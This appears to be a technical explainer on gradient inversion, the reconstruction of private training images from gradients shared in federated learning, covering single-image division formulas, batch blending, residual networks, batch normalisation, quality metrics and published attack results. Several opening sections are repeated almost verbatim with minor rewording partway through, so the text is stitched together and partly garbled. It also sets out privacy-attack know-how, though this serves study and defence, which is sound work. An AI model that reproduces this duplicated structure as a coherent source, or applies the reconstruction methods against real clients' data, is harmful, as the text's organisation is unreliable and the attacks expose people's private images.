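# Reconstructing batches of training images from gradients in residual networks and other deep architectures

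## How a shared gradient carries a batch of images

Gradient inversion is an attack that rebuilds private training data from a gradient. A gradient is a list of numbers, one for every adjustable weight in a neural network, that shows how to change each weight to reduce the network's error on the data it has just processed. Hospitals that each hold their own scans, for example, can train a model together by sharing gradients instead of the scans. In *Deep Leakage from Gradients*, Zhu, Liu and Han (2019) reconstructed photographs almost identical to the originals from gradients, despite what they described as a long-standing belief that sharing gradients was safe.

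Ordinary training is less convenient for the attacker. A client usually averages its gradient over a batch of images, and the model is usually deep. Very often it is a residual network (ResNet), in which skip connections carry the input of each block of layers around that block. Larger batches and skip connections are both commonly believed to make the images harder to recover. There is good evidence that larger batches do so when the attacker doesn't modify the model, except in some cases where exact algebra separates the images. The belief about skip connections is disputed, and several experiments that tested it directly gave the opposite result.

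Model inversion is a different attack from gradient inversion. It starts from a trained model, without a shared gradient, and produces examples typical of the training data or sometimes actual training examples.

### What the client sends and what the server sees

The usual setting is federated learning, a name that comes from McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, who had phones in mind. In each round a server sends the current weights w to a random selection of clients. Client k runs its nₖ examples through the model, computes the average gradient gₖ and returns it. The server then moves the weights a small step against the combined gradient:

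w′ = w − η · Σₖ (nₖ/n) gₖ

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the step size, and n is the number of examples across all clients. McMahan and colleagues called this version FedSGD. Because phones upload slowly, they preferred FedAvg, in which each client takes several steps on its own data and returns the changed weights. FedAvg cut the number of communication rounds by a factor of 10 to 100.

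If the client takes only one step, the two versions are equivalent for an attacker, because the server can subtract the returned weights from the ones it sent and divide by η to get the gradient gₖ. After several steps, the difference is a sum of gradients, each computed at slightly different weights. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning*, a survey that includes experiments, describe reconstruction as significantly harder in that case and note that attack studies often assume a single step. Geiping, Bauermeister and colleagues (2020), in *Inverting Gradients*, found no loss of reconstruction quality after 100 local steps, though only with one image and an untrained network.

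McMahan and colleagues argued that an update can never contain more information than the raw data and will generally contain much less. But they warned in a footnote that the gradient of a simple word-counting model reveals exactly which words a user typed. The idea that batches protect images already appears in the same footnote, where they called the sum of many gradients from a convolutional network a harder target, "though attacks are still possible".

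Most of the research assumes an honest-but-curious server, whose operator follows the protocol but tries to learn what they can from the updates that arrive. In the version that Geiping and colleagues set out, the server may store and analyse each user's update separately, but it may not change the architecture or send out weights that do not represent the real model. The attacker knows the architecture, the weights, the loss function (the formula for the network's error) and the gradient, but not the images. Often the attacker also has the labels, since other researchers had shown how to work them out from the gradient of a classifier's last layer, and Geiping and colleagues treat them as known. An attacker who changes the model so that the returned gradient reveals more is a different and stronger opponent. Some systems have no central server, and in those, as Zhu and colleagues point out,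 any participant can attack its neighbours.

### One image: dividing one gradient by another

A fully connected layer is the easiest place to see the leak. Each of its neurons multiplies every input number by a weight, adds up the products, and then adds one more adjustable number, the bias:

z = w·x + b

If the layer comes first in the network, x is the image itself, written out as a list of pixel values. Training computes an error signal for the neuron, δ = ∂ℓ/∂z, the rate at which the loss ℓ changes as z changes. A small change in one weight moves z in proportion to the input number which that weight multiplies. A small change in the bias moves z by the same amount as the bias. By the chain rule, then,

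∂ℓ/∂w = δ·x  and  ∂ℓ/∂b = δ

and so

x = (∂ℓ/∂w) / (∂ℓ/∂b)

For an image of two pixels, (1, 0), and an error signal of 0.2, the weight gradient is (0.2, 0) and the bias gradient is 0.2. Dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient recovers the image, (1, 0). *Privacy-Preserving Deep Learning via Additively Homomorphic Encryption* (Phong, Aono and colleagues, 2017) introduced this formula and proposed encrypting the gradients as a remedy.

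The calculation doesn't depend on the rest of the network, because later layers affect this neuron's gradient only through δ, which cancels as long as it isn't zero. It often is zero, because the common activation function ReLU replaces negative outputs with zero, so a neuron with a negative z has no error signal. Every active neuron in the layer gives another copy of x, and Zhu and Blaschko (2020), in *R-GAP*, note that an attacker can average the copies if the gradients are noisy.

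They also note that the formula does not work for a layer without a bias, since there is no bias gradient to divide by. But Geiping and colleagues proved that one bias can be enough. If a layer with a bias has only fully connected layers before it, dividing its weight gradient by its bias gradient gives its input, which is the output of the previous layer. The attacker knows the weights, so they can also calculate the error signal at that output, divide the previous layer's weight gradient by it, and repeat this back to the image. This works as long as every layer has at least one nonzero error signal.

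### Two images: a blend

A client with two images returns the average of their gradients. Let the images be (1, 0) and (0, 1), and let the same neuron have an error signal of 0.2 on (1, 0) and 0.6 on (0, 1). The separate weight gradients are (0.2, 0) and (0, 0.6), with an average of (0.1, 0.3). The bias gradients are 0.2 and 0.6, with an average of 0.4. The division gives

(0.1, 0.3) / 0.4 = (0.25, 0.75)

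This is neither image. It is one quarter of (1, 0) and three quarters of (0, 1), in proportion to the error signals. For a batch of B images the division returns

Σᵢ δᵢxᵢ / Σᵢ δᵢ

with the factor 1/B cancelling out.

The attacker sees only 0.4 and (0.1, 0.3), which other batches could also produce. For example, two copies of the image (0.25, 0.75), each with an error signal of 0.4, would give the same gradient at this neuron. The blend can also fall outside the range of pixel values. With error signals of 0.2 and −0.6, the division returns (−0.5, 1.5).

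Each neuron blends the same images in its own proportions, so a wide layer gives the attacker many different mixtures of them. A neuron that responds to only one image returns that image exactly. Guo and colleagues show a clean picture from a neuron that one image activates, and something like a double exposure from a neuron that two images activate.

### Unknowns, order and labels

Each extra image in a batch adds more unknown pixels, but the gradient still has one entry per weight. By this count alone, an attacker can still have as many gradient entries as unknown pixels, even for a large batch. One of the networks that McMahan and colleagues trained, a small convolutional network for handwritten digits, has 1,663,370 weights. A digit image has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, so the gradient has about as many entries as 2,100 such images have pixels.

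But having more gradient entries than pixels does not guarantee a solution. Geiping and colleagues note that the difficulty then depends on how non-linear the map from image to gradient is, and on its conditioning, meaning how much a small discrepancy in the gradient can distort the reconstructed image. The entries are also spread very unevenly, with more than 96 per cent of that digit network's weights in a single fully connected layer near the end.

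Guo and colleagues offer a theorem about gradient matching, in which the attacker adjusts dummy images until their gradient agrees with the observed one. In their bound, the reconstruction error grows with the square root of the batch size times the number of values in each image. I would not put much weight on this theorem.

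## How a shared gradient carries a batch of images

Gradient inversion attacks rebuild private training data from a gradient. A gradient is a list of numbers, one for each weight in a neural network, showing how that weight should change to reduce the network's error on the data it has just processed. Hospitals, for example, can train a model together by exchanging gradients instead of their scans. Zhu, Liu and Han (2019) wrote in *Deep Leakage from Gradients* that people had long believed this was safe, and then used gradients to reconstruct photographs almost identical to the originals.

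Ordinary training is less convenient for the attacker. A client usually averages its gradient over a batch of images, and the model is usually deep. It is often a residual network (ResNet), in which skip connections carry the input of each block of layers around that block. Larger batches and skip connections are both commonly believed to make the images harder to recover. There is good evidence that larger batches do so when the attacker doesn't modify the model, except in some cases where exact algebra separates the images. The effect of skip connections is disputed, and several direct tests found the opposite.

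Model inversion, despite the similar name, is a different attack. It starts from a trained model, without a shared gradient, and produces typical or sometimes actual training examples.

### What the client sends and what the server sees

The usual setting is federated learning, a name that comes from McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, who had phones in mind. In each round a server sends the current weights w to a random selection of clients. Client k runs its nₖ examples through the model, computes the average gradient gₖ and returns it. The server then moves the weights a small step against the combined gradient:

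w′ = w − η · Σₖ (nₖ/n) gₖ

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the step size, and n is the number of examples across all clients. McMahan and colleagues called this version FedSGD. Because phones upload slowly, McMahan and colleagues preferred FedAvg, in which each client takes several steps on its own data and returns the updated weights. This cut the number of communication rounds by a factor of 10 to 100.

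If the client takes only one step, sending back its updated weights reveals as much to an attacker as sending the gradient. The returned weights differ from the ones the server sent by exactly η·gₖ, so the server can subtract one from the other and divide by η to get the gradient. After several steps, the difference is a sum of gradients, each computed at slightly different weights. In *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning*, a survey with its own experiments, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe reconstruction after several steps as significantly harder, and note that attack studies often assume a single step. In *Inverting Gradients*, Geiping, Bauermeister and colleagues (2020) saw no loss of quality after 100 local steps, though they used only one image and an untrained network.

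McMahan and colleagues argued that an update can never contain more information than the raw data and will generally contain much less. But they warned in a footnote that the gradient of a simple word-counting model reveals exactly which words a user typed. They already suggested that batching helps protect images, calling the sum of many gradients from a convolutional network a harder target, "though attacks are still possible".

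Most of the research assumes an honest-but-curious server, whose operator follows the protocol but tries to learn what they can from the updates users send. In Geiping and colleagues' version, the server may store and analyse each user's update separately, but it may not change the architecture or send out weights that do not represent the real model. The attacker knows the architecture, the weights, the loss function (the formula for the network's error) and the gradient, and tries to recover the images. Often the attacker has the labels too, since earlier work had shown how to read them off the gradient of a classifier's last layer, and Geiping and colleagues treat them as known. An attacker who changes the model so that the returned gradient reveals more is stronger. Zhu and colleagues point out that in systems with no central server, any participant can attack its neighbours.

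### One image: dividing one gradient by another

A fully connected layer is the easiest place to see the leak. Each of its neurons multiplies every input number by a weight, adds up the products, and then adds one more adjustable number, the bias:

z = w·x + b

If the layer comes first in the network, x is the image itself, written out as a list of pixel values. Training computes an error signal for the neuron, δ = ∂ℓ/∂z, the rate at which the loss ℓ changes as z changes. A small change in one weight moves z in proportion to the input number which that weight multiplies. A small change in the bias moves z by the same amount as the bias. By the chain rule, then,

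∂ℓ/∂w = δ·x  and  ∂ℓ/∂b = δ

and so

x = (∂ℓ/∂w) / (∂ℓ/∂b)

For an image of two pixels, (1, 0), and an error signal of 0.2, the weight gradient is (0.2, 0) and the bias gradient is 0.2. Dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient recovers the image, (1, 0). *Privacy-Preserving Deep Learning via Additively Homomorphic Encryption* (Phong, Aono and colleagues, 2017) introduced this formula and proposed encrypting the gradients as a remedy.

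The calculation requires no information about the rest of the network. However many layers follow, they affect this neuron's gradient only through δ, which cancels as long as it isn't zero. It often is zero, because the common activation function ReLU replaces negative outputs with zero, so a neuron with a negative z has no error signal. Every active neuron in the layer gives another copy of x, and *R-GAP* (Zhu and Blaschko, 2020) notes that an attacker can average the copies if the gradients are noisy.

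The formula fails for a layer without a bias, because there is no bias gradient to divide by. Geiping and colleagues proved that one bias can still be enough. Suppose a layer with a bias has only fully connected layers before it. Division there returns the layer's input, which is the output of the previous layer. Because the attacker knows the weights, they can also calculate the error signal at that output, divide the previous layer's weight gradient by it to get that layer's input, and repeat this back to the image. This works as long as every layer has at least one nonzero error signal.

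### Two images: a blend

A client with two images returns the average of their gradients. Let the images be (1, 0) and (0, 1), and let the same neuron have an error signal of 0.2 on (1, 0) and 0.6 on (0, 1). The separate weight gradients are (0.2, 0) and (0, 0.6), with an average of (0.1, 0.3). The bias gradients are 0.2 and 0.6, with an average of 0.4. The division gives

(0.1, 0.3) / 0.4 = (0.25, 0.75)

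This is neither image. It is one quarter of (1, 0) and three quarters of (0, 1), in proportion to the error signals. For a batch of B images the division returns

Σᵢ δᵢxᵢ / Σᵢ δᵢ

with the factor 1/B cancelling out.

The attacker sees only 0.4 and (0.1, 0.3), which other batches could also produce. For example, two copies of the image (0.25, 0.75), each with an error signal of 0.4, would give the same gradient at this neuron. The blend need not even look like an image, since with error signals of 0.2 and −0.6 the division returns (−0.5, 1.5), which is outside the range of pixel values.

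A wide layer gives the attacker many different mixtures of the same images, because each neuron blends them in its own proportions. A neuron that responds to only one image gives the attacker that image exactly. Guo and colleagues show a clean picture recovered from a neuron that one image activates, and something like a double exposure from a neuron that two images activate.

### Unknowns, order and labels

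Each extra image adds a full set of unknown pixels, while the gradient keeps the same length, one entry per weight. By this count alone, an attacker can still have more gradient entries than unknown pixels, even for a large batch. For example, a small convolutional network that McMahan and colleagues trained to recognize handwritten digits has 1,663,370 weights. A digit image has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, so the gradient has as many entries as about 2,100 such images have pixels.

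But having more entries than pixels does not guarantee a solution. According to Geiping and colleagues, the difficulty then depends on how non-linear the map from image to gradient is, and on its conditioning, meaning how much a small error in the gradient can change the reconstructed image. The entries are also spread very unevenly across layers, with more than 96 per cent of the weights in that digit network in a single fully connected layer near the end.

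Guo and colleagues prove an upper bound on the reconstruction error of gradient matching, in which the attacker adjusts dummy images until their gradient agrees with the observed one. The bound grows with the square root of the total number of image values in the batch. However, the theorem assumes an objective with a single smooth valley, which deep networks do not generally provide. Its error is also the root of the summed squared error over the whole batch, which grows at that same rate even if the accuracy of each pixel stays the same. Their experiments are better evidence that larger batches make reconstruction harder, because the same attack on an 18-layer ResNet returned poorer images as the batch grew.

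A batch's gradient is an average over its images, so it does not depend on their order. A batch of B different images therefore has B! orderings that all produce the same gradient, which is 40,320 for eight images. An attacker does not need the original order, but Zhu and colleagues argued that their unmodified attack converged too slowly on batches because so many equivalent solutions gave the search no clear direction.

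Repeated labels make a batch harder to reconstruct, because images of the same class produce gradients that point in nearly the same direction. Guo and colleagues measured this with cosine similarity, which is 1 for gradients pointing the same way and 0 for unrelated ones. The similarity between one image's gradient and the gradient of its batch was −0.03 when no other image had the same label, 0.74 when two images shared it, 0.90 for three and 0.95 for four. In the batch with four, all four images had similarities between 0.945 and 0.972, so a matching attack has little to tell them apart by.

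CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32 × 32 photographs, has only ten classes, so any batch of more than ten images contains repeated labels. Geiping and colleagues avoided this in their small batches by picking images with different labels. That is reasonable in an experiment, but a real client's photographs may well be mostly from one class.

### Convolution

Image models rarely begin with a fully connected layer. They begin with convolutions. A convolution slides a small window of weights, called a filter, across the image and applies the same weights at every position p:

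z(p) = Σⱼ w(j)·x(p + j) + b

where j runs over the places in the window. Because all positions share the weights, the gradient adds up contributions from all positions:

∂ℓ/∂w(j) = Σₚ δ(p)·x(p + j)  and  ∂ℓ/∂b = Σₚ δ(p)

As in the two-image blend, division returns a weighted mixture, here of all the patches in the image. A convolution's gradient mixes the patches of one image the way a fully connected layer's gradient mixes the images of a batch, so mixing occurs even in a batch of one.

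The shortage of equations is severe in the first layer. The standard ResNet in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) takes ImageNet photographs cropped to 224 × 224 pixels in three colours, or 150,528 numbers per image. Its first layer has 64 filters of 7 × 7 × 3 weights, or 9,408 weights, so there are sixteen unknowns for every entry of that layer's gradient. Later layers can supply some of the missing equations. If an attacker already knows a layer's output, the layer's weights give one more equation for each output value. Zhu and Blaschko use these equations to work backwards from the last layer, solving a linear system at each step.

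A ResNet ends in a fully connected layer, and the division formula works there, but it recovers that layer's input rather than the image. The network has already averaged each of its final 7 × 7 feature maps down to one number, so for a single image the division returns 512 numbers from a ResNet-18 and 2,048 from a ResNet-50. Those numbers describe the image's content, and reconstructing the pixels from them takes a search such as gradient matching.

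### The residual block

The block that gives the residual network its name computes

f(x) = x + g(x)

where g is usually two or three convolutions with normalisation and ReLU between them, and the bare x is the skip connection. Where the block changes the size of the data, the skip connection has to change it too, and often does so with a small matrix of weights, giving f(x) = Wₛx + g(x).

He and colleagues introduced the residual block because very deep networks were hard to train. Without skip connections, their 34-layer network had a higher error rate on ImageNet than their 18-layer one, 28.54 per cent against 27.94. Adding skip connections cut the 34-layer network's error to 25.03 per cent. A plain skip connection adds no weights, so a ResNet and the same network without those connections have gradients of the same length, which makes it easier to compare how much the two leak.

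Skip connections also change how error signals travel back through the network. The signal at a block's input is the signal at its output plus a term that has passed back through g. Early layers therefore receive part of their signal directly, whatever the layers in between do to the rest.

ResNets come in two main versions. The original, post-activation version puts normalisation after each convolution and a ReLU after the addition. *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks* (2016) proposed a pre-activation version, with normalisation and ReLU before each convolution, so that the direct path runs uninterrupted through the whole network.

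### Batch normalisation

Batch normalisation (BatchNorm) rescales each channel, which is the output of one filter, to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, introduced it to speed up training. In training mode the layer uses the mean μ and variance σ² of the current batch:

y = γ·(x − μ)/√(σ² + ε) + β

The network learns γ and β, and ε is a tiny constant for numerical stability. In a convolutional network, μ and σ² are computed over every position of every image in the batch. Inference mode uses the same formula, but μ and σ² are averages stored from earlier training.

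Whether batch normalisation runs in training or inference mode matters a good deal to an attacker. In training mode, if one value in a channel is 1 for one image and 3 for another, the batch mean is 2, the variance is 1, and the normalised values are −1 and 1. If the 3 were a 7, the mean would be 4 and the variance 9, but the normalised values would still be −1 and 1. Only the batch statistics retain the actual levels. In inference mode, with a stored mean of 2 and a stored variance of 4, the values 1, 3 and 7 become −0.5, 0.5 and 2.5, whatever else is in the batch.

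With batch normalization in training mode, the output for each image depends on the other images in the batch, so the shared gradient is no longer an average of gradients that the client could have computed one image at a time. To imitate the client's calculation, an attacker has to know or estimate the batch mean μ and variance σ². Knowing them also gives the attacker a direct summary of the private batch. Ioffe and Szegedy observe that subtracting the mean cancels any bias in the preceding layer, so they leave that bias out, which removes the denominator of the division formula.

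### Measuring likeness: PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS

To say how good a reconstruction is, researchers compare it with the original, usually by one or more of three measures. Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) starts from the mean squared error (MSE), the average squared difference between corresponding pixels:

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(MAX² / MSE)

MAX is the largest possible pixel value, and the unit is the decibel (dB). A higher value means the reconstruction is closer to the original image. With pixel values from 0 to 1, an MSE of 0.01 gives 20 dB and an MSE of 0.001 gives 30 dB.

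The structural similarity index (SSIM) comes from *Image Quality Assessment* (Wang, Bovik and colleagues, 2004). It compares small regions of the two images for brightness, contrast and structure, which is the pattern left after evening out brightness and contrast. Identical images score 1. To show why PSNR was not enough, Wang and colleagues distorted one photograph of a boat in five ways, each with an MSE of 210 on pixel values from 0 to 255, or a PSNR of about 24.9 dB. A uniform change of brightness scored 0.99 on SSIM, a contrast stretch 0.92, speckled noise 0.77, blur 0.71 and heavy JPEG compression 0.69.

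A lower learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS) score means that two images are closer. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018) noted that blurring an image changes its appearance a lot but produces very little squared error. They instead fed both images through a trained network and compared its internal feature maps. To weight the channels, they collected 484,000 human judgments, mostly on which of two distorted patches looked closer to an original. LPIPS has several configurations that use different networks to supply the features, and their scores are not interchangeable. *Locally Adaptive Structure and Texture Similarity for Image Quality Assessment* (2021) uses the VGG configuration.

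These values are hard to compare across papers. PSNR depends heavily on the original pictures. A plain grey rectangle, which contains nothing of the original, scores about 12 dB against a photograph whose pixels vary around that grey with a standard deviation of 0.25, and 20 dB against a low-contrast photograph with a standard deviation of 0.1. Resolution also differs, sometimes within one paper. *Breaking the Privacy Promise* (2026), on attacks against vision transformers, uses CIFAR-10 images at 32 × 32 pixels, pictures of cars at 64 × 64 and faces at 128 × 128.

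Even on the same images, a higher decibel score doesn't always mean a better-looking reconstruction. Geiping and colleagues attacked a small ResNet on 100 CIFAR-10 images, and their reconstructions averaged 19.83 dB when the network was untrained and 13.95 dB when it was trained, yet those from the trained network looked better. A gap of a few decibels between two attacks means little unless the images, resolution, batch size and state of the network are all the same.

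## The first optimisation attacks and their dependence on batch size

When division returns only a blend of images, an attacker can still use gradient matching, which adjusts dummy images until their gradient agrees with the one the client sent. Most attacks that an honest-but-curious server can run against a deep network are versions of this method.

Zhu and colleagues made optimisation attacks well known in 2019, but others had used them shortly before. Geiping and colleagues credit *Beyond Inferring Class Representatives* (2018) with recovering a single image this way from a four-layer convolutional network, using a generative model to clean up the result.

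### Guessing an image and its label

The attack in *Deep Leakage from Gradients* starts with random noise, in the form of a dummy image x′ and a dummy label y′. The label is a list with one number per class, which a softmax function turns into probabilities that add up to 1. The attacker computes the dummy gradient ∇W′ from this pair and measures its distance from the observed gradient ∇W:

D = ‖∇W′ − ∇W‖²

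This is the squared difference at each weight, added up over all the weights. The attacker then moves the dummy image and label a small step in the direction that reduces D, and repeats:

x′ ← x′ − η · ∂D/∂x′  and  y′ ← y′ − η · ∂D/∂y′

Computing ∂D/∂x′ takes second derivatives, because the dummy gradient is already a derivative of the loss with respect to the weights, and the attacker has to differentiate it again with respect to the pixels. ReLU is poorly suited to this because its slope is either 0 or 1, so its second derivative is zero everywhere except at the corner, where it doesn't exist. Zhu and colleagues replaced ReLU with the sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped function. They also removed the strides, which make a filter skip positions and so shrink the image, and left the weights at their random starting values. Under those conditions they recovered handwritten digits, house numbers, small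 photographs and faces from a 56-layer ResNet, with a mean squared error below 0.03 on pixel values from 0 to 1.

For batches, Zhu and colleagues updated one dummy image per iteration, in turn, instead of all of them at once. On a ResNet-20, they needed 270 iterations for one CIFAR image, 602 for two, 1,173 for four and 2,711 for eight. Each image therefore received about 270, 301, 293 and 339 updates respectively, so the search was not much harder per image. Total computation rises faster than the iteration count if the attacker recomputes the whole batch's gradient every time, because eight images took ten times as many iterations as one and each iteration would require about eight times the work. The images recovered from batches also had more stray pixels.

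The largest batch Zhu and colleagues tried had eight images. A reviewer for NeurIPS, which published the paper, called it borderline and wrote that the attack "may not be plausible in scenarios where gradients are batched".

The attack also had trouble with single images, often failing to converge or settling on the wrong label, as Zhao, Mopuri and Bilen (2020) reported in *iDLG*. They pointed out that the attacker doesn't need to search for the label, at least with one image and the usual cross-entropy loss. With that loss, the error signal for each class at the network's output is its predicted probability, with 1 subtracted for the true class. If the network predicts 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 and the third class is correct, the signals are 0.2, 0.5 and −0.7, and the only negative one identifies the label. Most later attacks determine the labels first, which requires further methods for batches,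 and then search only for the images.

### Cosine distance and total variation

Geiping and colleagues wanted an attack that worked on ordinary networks, with ReLU, strides and trained weights. They argued that the length of a gradient mostly reflects how well the network already fits an image, while its direction carries information about the image itself. A trained network produces much shorter gradients than an untrained one. They therefore replaced squared distance with cosine distance, which compares only directions:

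1 − ⟨∇W′, ∇W⟩ / (‖∇W′‖ · ‖∇W‖) + α · TV(x′)

For example, the gradients (3, 4) and (0.3, 0.4) have a squared distance of 20.25 but a cosine distance of 0. The last term, total variation, is a simple image prior weighted by α. It adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, so it penalises speckle and favours smooth images. Geiping and colleagues also restricted the search to valid pixel values. They replaced L-BFGS, the optimiser that Zhu and colleagues had used, with Adam, which works better with ReLU. They gave Adam only the sign of each pixel's derivative.

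They compared the two approaches on 100 CIFAR-10 images, attacked one at a time, and gave the older method up to 16 fresh starts per image. The scores are average PSNR in decibels:

| Network | Squared distance, L-BFGS | Cosine distance, Adam |
|---|---|---|
| Small sigmoid network, untrained | 46.25 | 18.00 |
| Small sigmoid network, trained | 13.24 | 18.08 |
| ResNet-20, untrained | 10.29 | 19.83 |
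| ResNet-20, trained | 6.90 | 13.95 |

The older attack by Zhu and colleagues was nearly perfect on the kind of network they had built for it but failed on the ResNet, where it scored lower than a plain grey rectangle often would. Geiping and colleagues also wrote that Zhu and colleagues had discussed deeper networks without giving tangible results. That is harsh, because Zhu and colleagues did report iteration counts for ResNet-20, although for a version without ReLU or strides.

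In a separate test on a trained ResNet-18 and ten images, Geiping and colleagues changed one part of their attack at a time. The full attack averaged 20.12 dB. Switching to squared distance lowered the average to 15.13 dB, and switching to L-BFGS lowered it to 5.13 dB. Removing total variation lowered it only to 19.96 dB, a difference well within the noise. At this resolution, the total variation prior had almost no effect, and the choice of optimiser mattered most.

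Their most striking pictures came from single ImageNet photographs and trained networks, a ResNet-18 and a ResNet-152. For the ResNet-152 they took every thousandth image of the validation set, so they did not hand-pick the successes. Two photographs of tench, a freshwater fish, came out clearly, but the reconstruction of a black swan showed almost nothing usable. A snake and a gecko each appeared twice in their reconstructions, and few objects kept their original position. The researchers attributed this to data augmentation, the random cropping and flipping of training images, which makes a network less sensitive to where things are. The reconstructions also exaggerated typical features of a class, such as an owl's large eyes. The ResNet-18 pictures did not reveal the lettering on an ambulance or the number of petals on a flower. An attacker can therefore learn what a photograph shows and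 often roughly how it looks, but can't rely on the details.

Geiping and colleagues concluded from these pictures, and from CIFAR-10 tests on ResNets of different depths, that depth protects very little.

### A batch of 100

They then attacked the averaged gradient of 100 CIFAR-100 images, each 32 × 32 pixels, on a wide 32-layer ResNet. Most of the reconstructions were unrecognisable. The paper shows the five most recognisable ones, and the researchers say that several images are recoverable but don't give a count. This suggests that at most a handful of the hundred images were recoverable, and the estimate comes from a single batch.

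Some reconstructed images were badly distorted while others were still easy to recognise. This surprised the researchers, who had thought that averaging the gradients might blur all the images equally. An average score for a batch can hide the privacy loss of a client whose photograph is recovered clearly when the other 99 are not.

Measurements on smaller batches were more systematic. On an untrained eight-layer convolutional network, with five training steps in both cases, reconstructions averaged 25.05 dB for a single CIFAR-10 image and 16.58 dB for a batch of eight.

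### Later measurements on residual networks

Guo and colleagues ran the attack of Geiping and colleagues for 24,000 iterations on 64 images from each of several datasets, with the labels known. Reconstruction quality fell as batch size and image resolution increased, and it was worse on trained networks than on untrained ones.

Repeated labels reduced reconstruction quality further. In CIFAR-10 batches of four images, the reconstructions scored 22.03 dB when all four labels differed, 19.95 dB when two images shared a label, 18.36 dB when three did, and 14.03 dB when all four did. Batch size alone is therefore a poor guide to how well a batch protects its images.

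The choice of network mattered even more. On CIFAR-100, Guo and colleagues got worse results from a ResNet-50 with one image than from a ResNet-18 with a batch of 64. This is hard to reconcile with Geiping and colleagues, who found that depth makes the attack only a little harder. Guo and colleagues suggest that the search gets stuck more easily in larger networks. If so, the outcome may depend heavily on how each team tuned its search, and neither result is good evidence of what the gradient contains.

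Du, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK* (the title is short for "systematisation of knowledge", a kind of critical survey), concluded that gradient inversion poses only a limited threat to practical federated learning. Among their tests was a series of batch sizes on a freshly initialised ResNet-18, with an attack that adjusts the pixels directly. A lower LPIPS means a closer likeness:

| Images in the batch | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 50 | 80 | 100 |
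|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LPIPS | 0.034 | 0.065 | 0.079 | 0.093 | 0.117 | 0.122 | 0.123 |

Du and colleagues treat any reconstruction that scores above 0.1 as unrecognisable, which puts the batch size limit somewhere between 20 and 50 small images. The threshold is their own convention, and the scores are averages, so the results don't rule out the occasional clear image that Geiping and colleagues found in a batch of 100.

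Du and colleagues also attacked nine networks during 100 rounds of federated training on CIFAR-10, and found that the attack worked only in the early rounds. On VGG-11, a plain convolutional network, the PSNR stayed below 10 dB after about 15 rounds. One explanation, from Guo and colleagues, is that a trained network produces similar gradients for different images, which makes the images harder for the attacker to tell apart. But Geiping and colleagues had reached 20 dB on a trained ResNet-18 with the same dataset. The teams trained their networks differently, and may also have differed in whether they assumed that the attacker knew the batch statistics, which Du and colleagues consider too strong an assumption for practical systems.

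Later rounds may also offer less protection than they seem to, because the server receives the early updates too and can store them. A client that trains on the same photographs from the first round onward has already sent gradients from the stage when the network was easiest to attack.

### When the client takes several steps

If the client takes U steps before it returns its weights, the server can recover only the sum of the gradients:

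(w₀ − w_U) / η = g₀ + g₁ + … + g_{U−1}

where g₀ is the gradient at the weights the server sent and each later gradient belongs to weights the server never saw. An attacker can ignore this and treat the sum as a single gradient, or can simulate the client by running the dummy images through the same training steps and comparing the total change. Simulation requires the client's learning rate, number of steps and batch size.

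Geiping and colleagues simulated a client that takes several training steps. For a batch of eight images, they got a reconstruction PSNR of 16.49 dB after one step and 16.58 dB after five, so the extra steps did no harm. When the client instead split the eight images into pairs and took four steps, the PSNR fell to 14.66 dB. Their test with 100 steps on one image used a learning rate of 0.0001, at which the weights barely move. All 100 gradients are therefore probably almost the same, and their sum points in nearly the same direction as the first gradient, g₀. Since cosine distance ignores the difference in length, I expect almost any attack that works on one step would also work in that test.

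Du and colleagues first tested an attacker who treats the sum as one gradient. With batches of four CIFAR-10 images, LPIPS rose from 0.019 after one step to 0.123 after two and 0.252 after eight. With batches of eight CIFAR-100 images it rose more slowly, from 0.005 to 0.040 and then 0.227.

In the next test, the client trained on several mini-batches in turn, and here simulation hardly helped. After ten mini-batches of CIFAR-10 images, LPIPS was 0.143 for an attacker who simulated the client and 0.145 for one who didn't. But each additional step also added images, so ten mini-batches of eight meant 80 images. Without simulation, the CIFAR-100 score for 80 images was 0.127, compared with 0.122 for 80 images in a single batch in the series above. If the two tests are comparable, most of the loss in quality came from the number of images and very little from the number of steps.

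Guo and colleagues found that simulation helped. On CIFAR-100, with five passes over the data in batches of 16, the attacker averaged 14.85 dB with full knowledge of the client's settings and 11.03 dB without simulation, though both scores are poor. With one pass and full knowledge, the attacker did better against batches of 16 (14.50 dB) than against batches of one (12.02 dB), probably because larger batches mean fewer steps per pass. A client who trains for several steps therefore can't assume that a larger batch size gives more protection.

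None of these tests comes close to real use, where a client with thousands of images might take hundreds of steps. Guo and colleagues recommend several local steps and larger batches as a defence, but Geiping and colleagues concluded that only provable differential privacy, which limits how much any single example can affect what a client sends, can guarantee security.

### Missing information, a hard search or unknown labels

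The right advice depends on whether the attacks fail because the gradient of a large batch doesn't contain the images or because the search is too hard. No future attack will recover the images in the first case, but a better optimiser could suddenly remove the protection in the second.

Unknown labels hampered the original attack, which searched for labels and images together. But they do not fully explain why reconstruction quality falls with batch size, because quality still fell when Guo and colleagues gave their attacker the labels.

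The gradient necessarily loses information about the images once the batch is large enough. Du and colleagues argue that if a batch has more pixel values than the network has weights, some other batch produces the same gradient. Their proof uses a linear approximation, but the conclusion holds wherever the gradient changes continuously with the images, because a continuous map can't send a larger number of values to a smaller number without collisions. For a ResNet-18, which has about 11 million weights, and CIFAR images, which have 3,072 values each, this limit is about 3,600 images. The attack by Du and colleagues failed at a much smaller batch size, somewhere between 20 and 50.

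Information can run out earlier than the count implies. An attacker can't tell from the reconstruction alone whether this has happened, but a researcher who has the original images can check how well they match the gradient. If they match better than the reconstruction does, the search stopped too early. If a wrong reconstruction matches just as well, the gradient did not contain enough information to identify the images.

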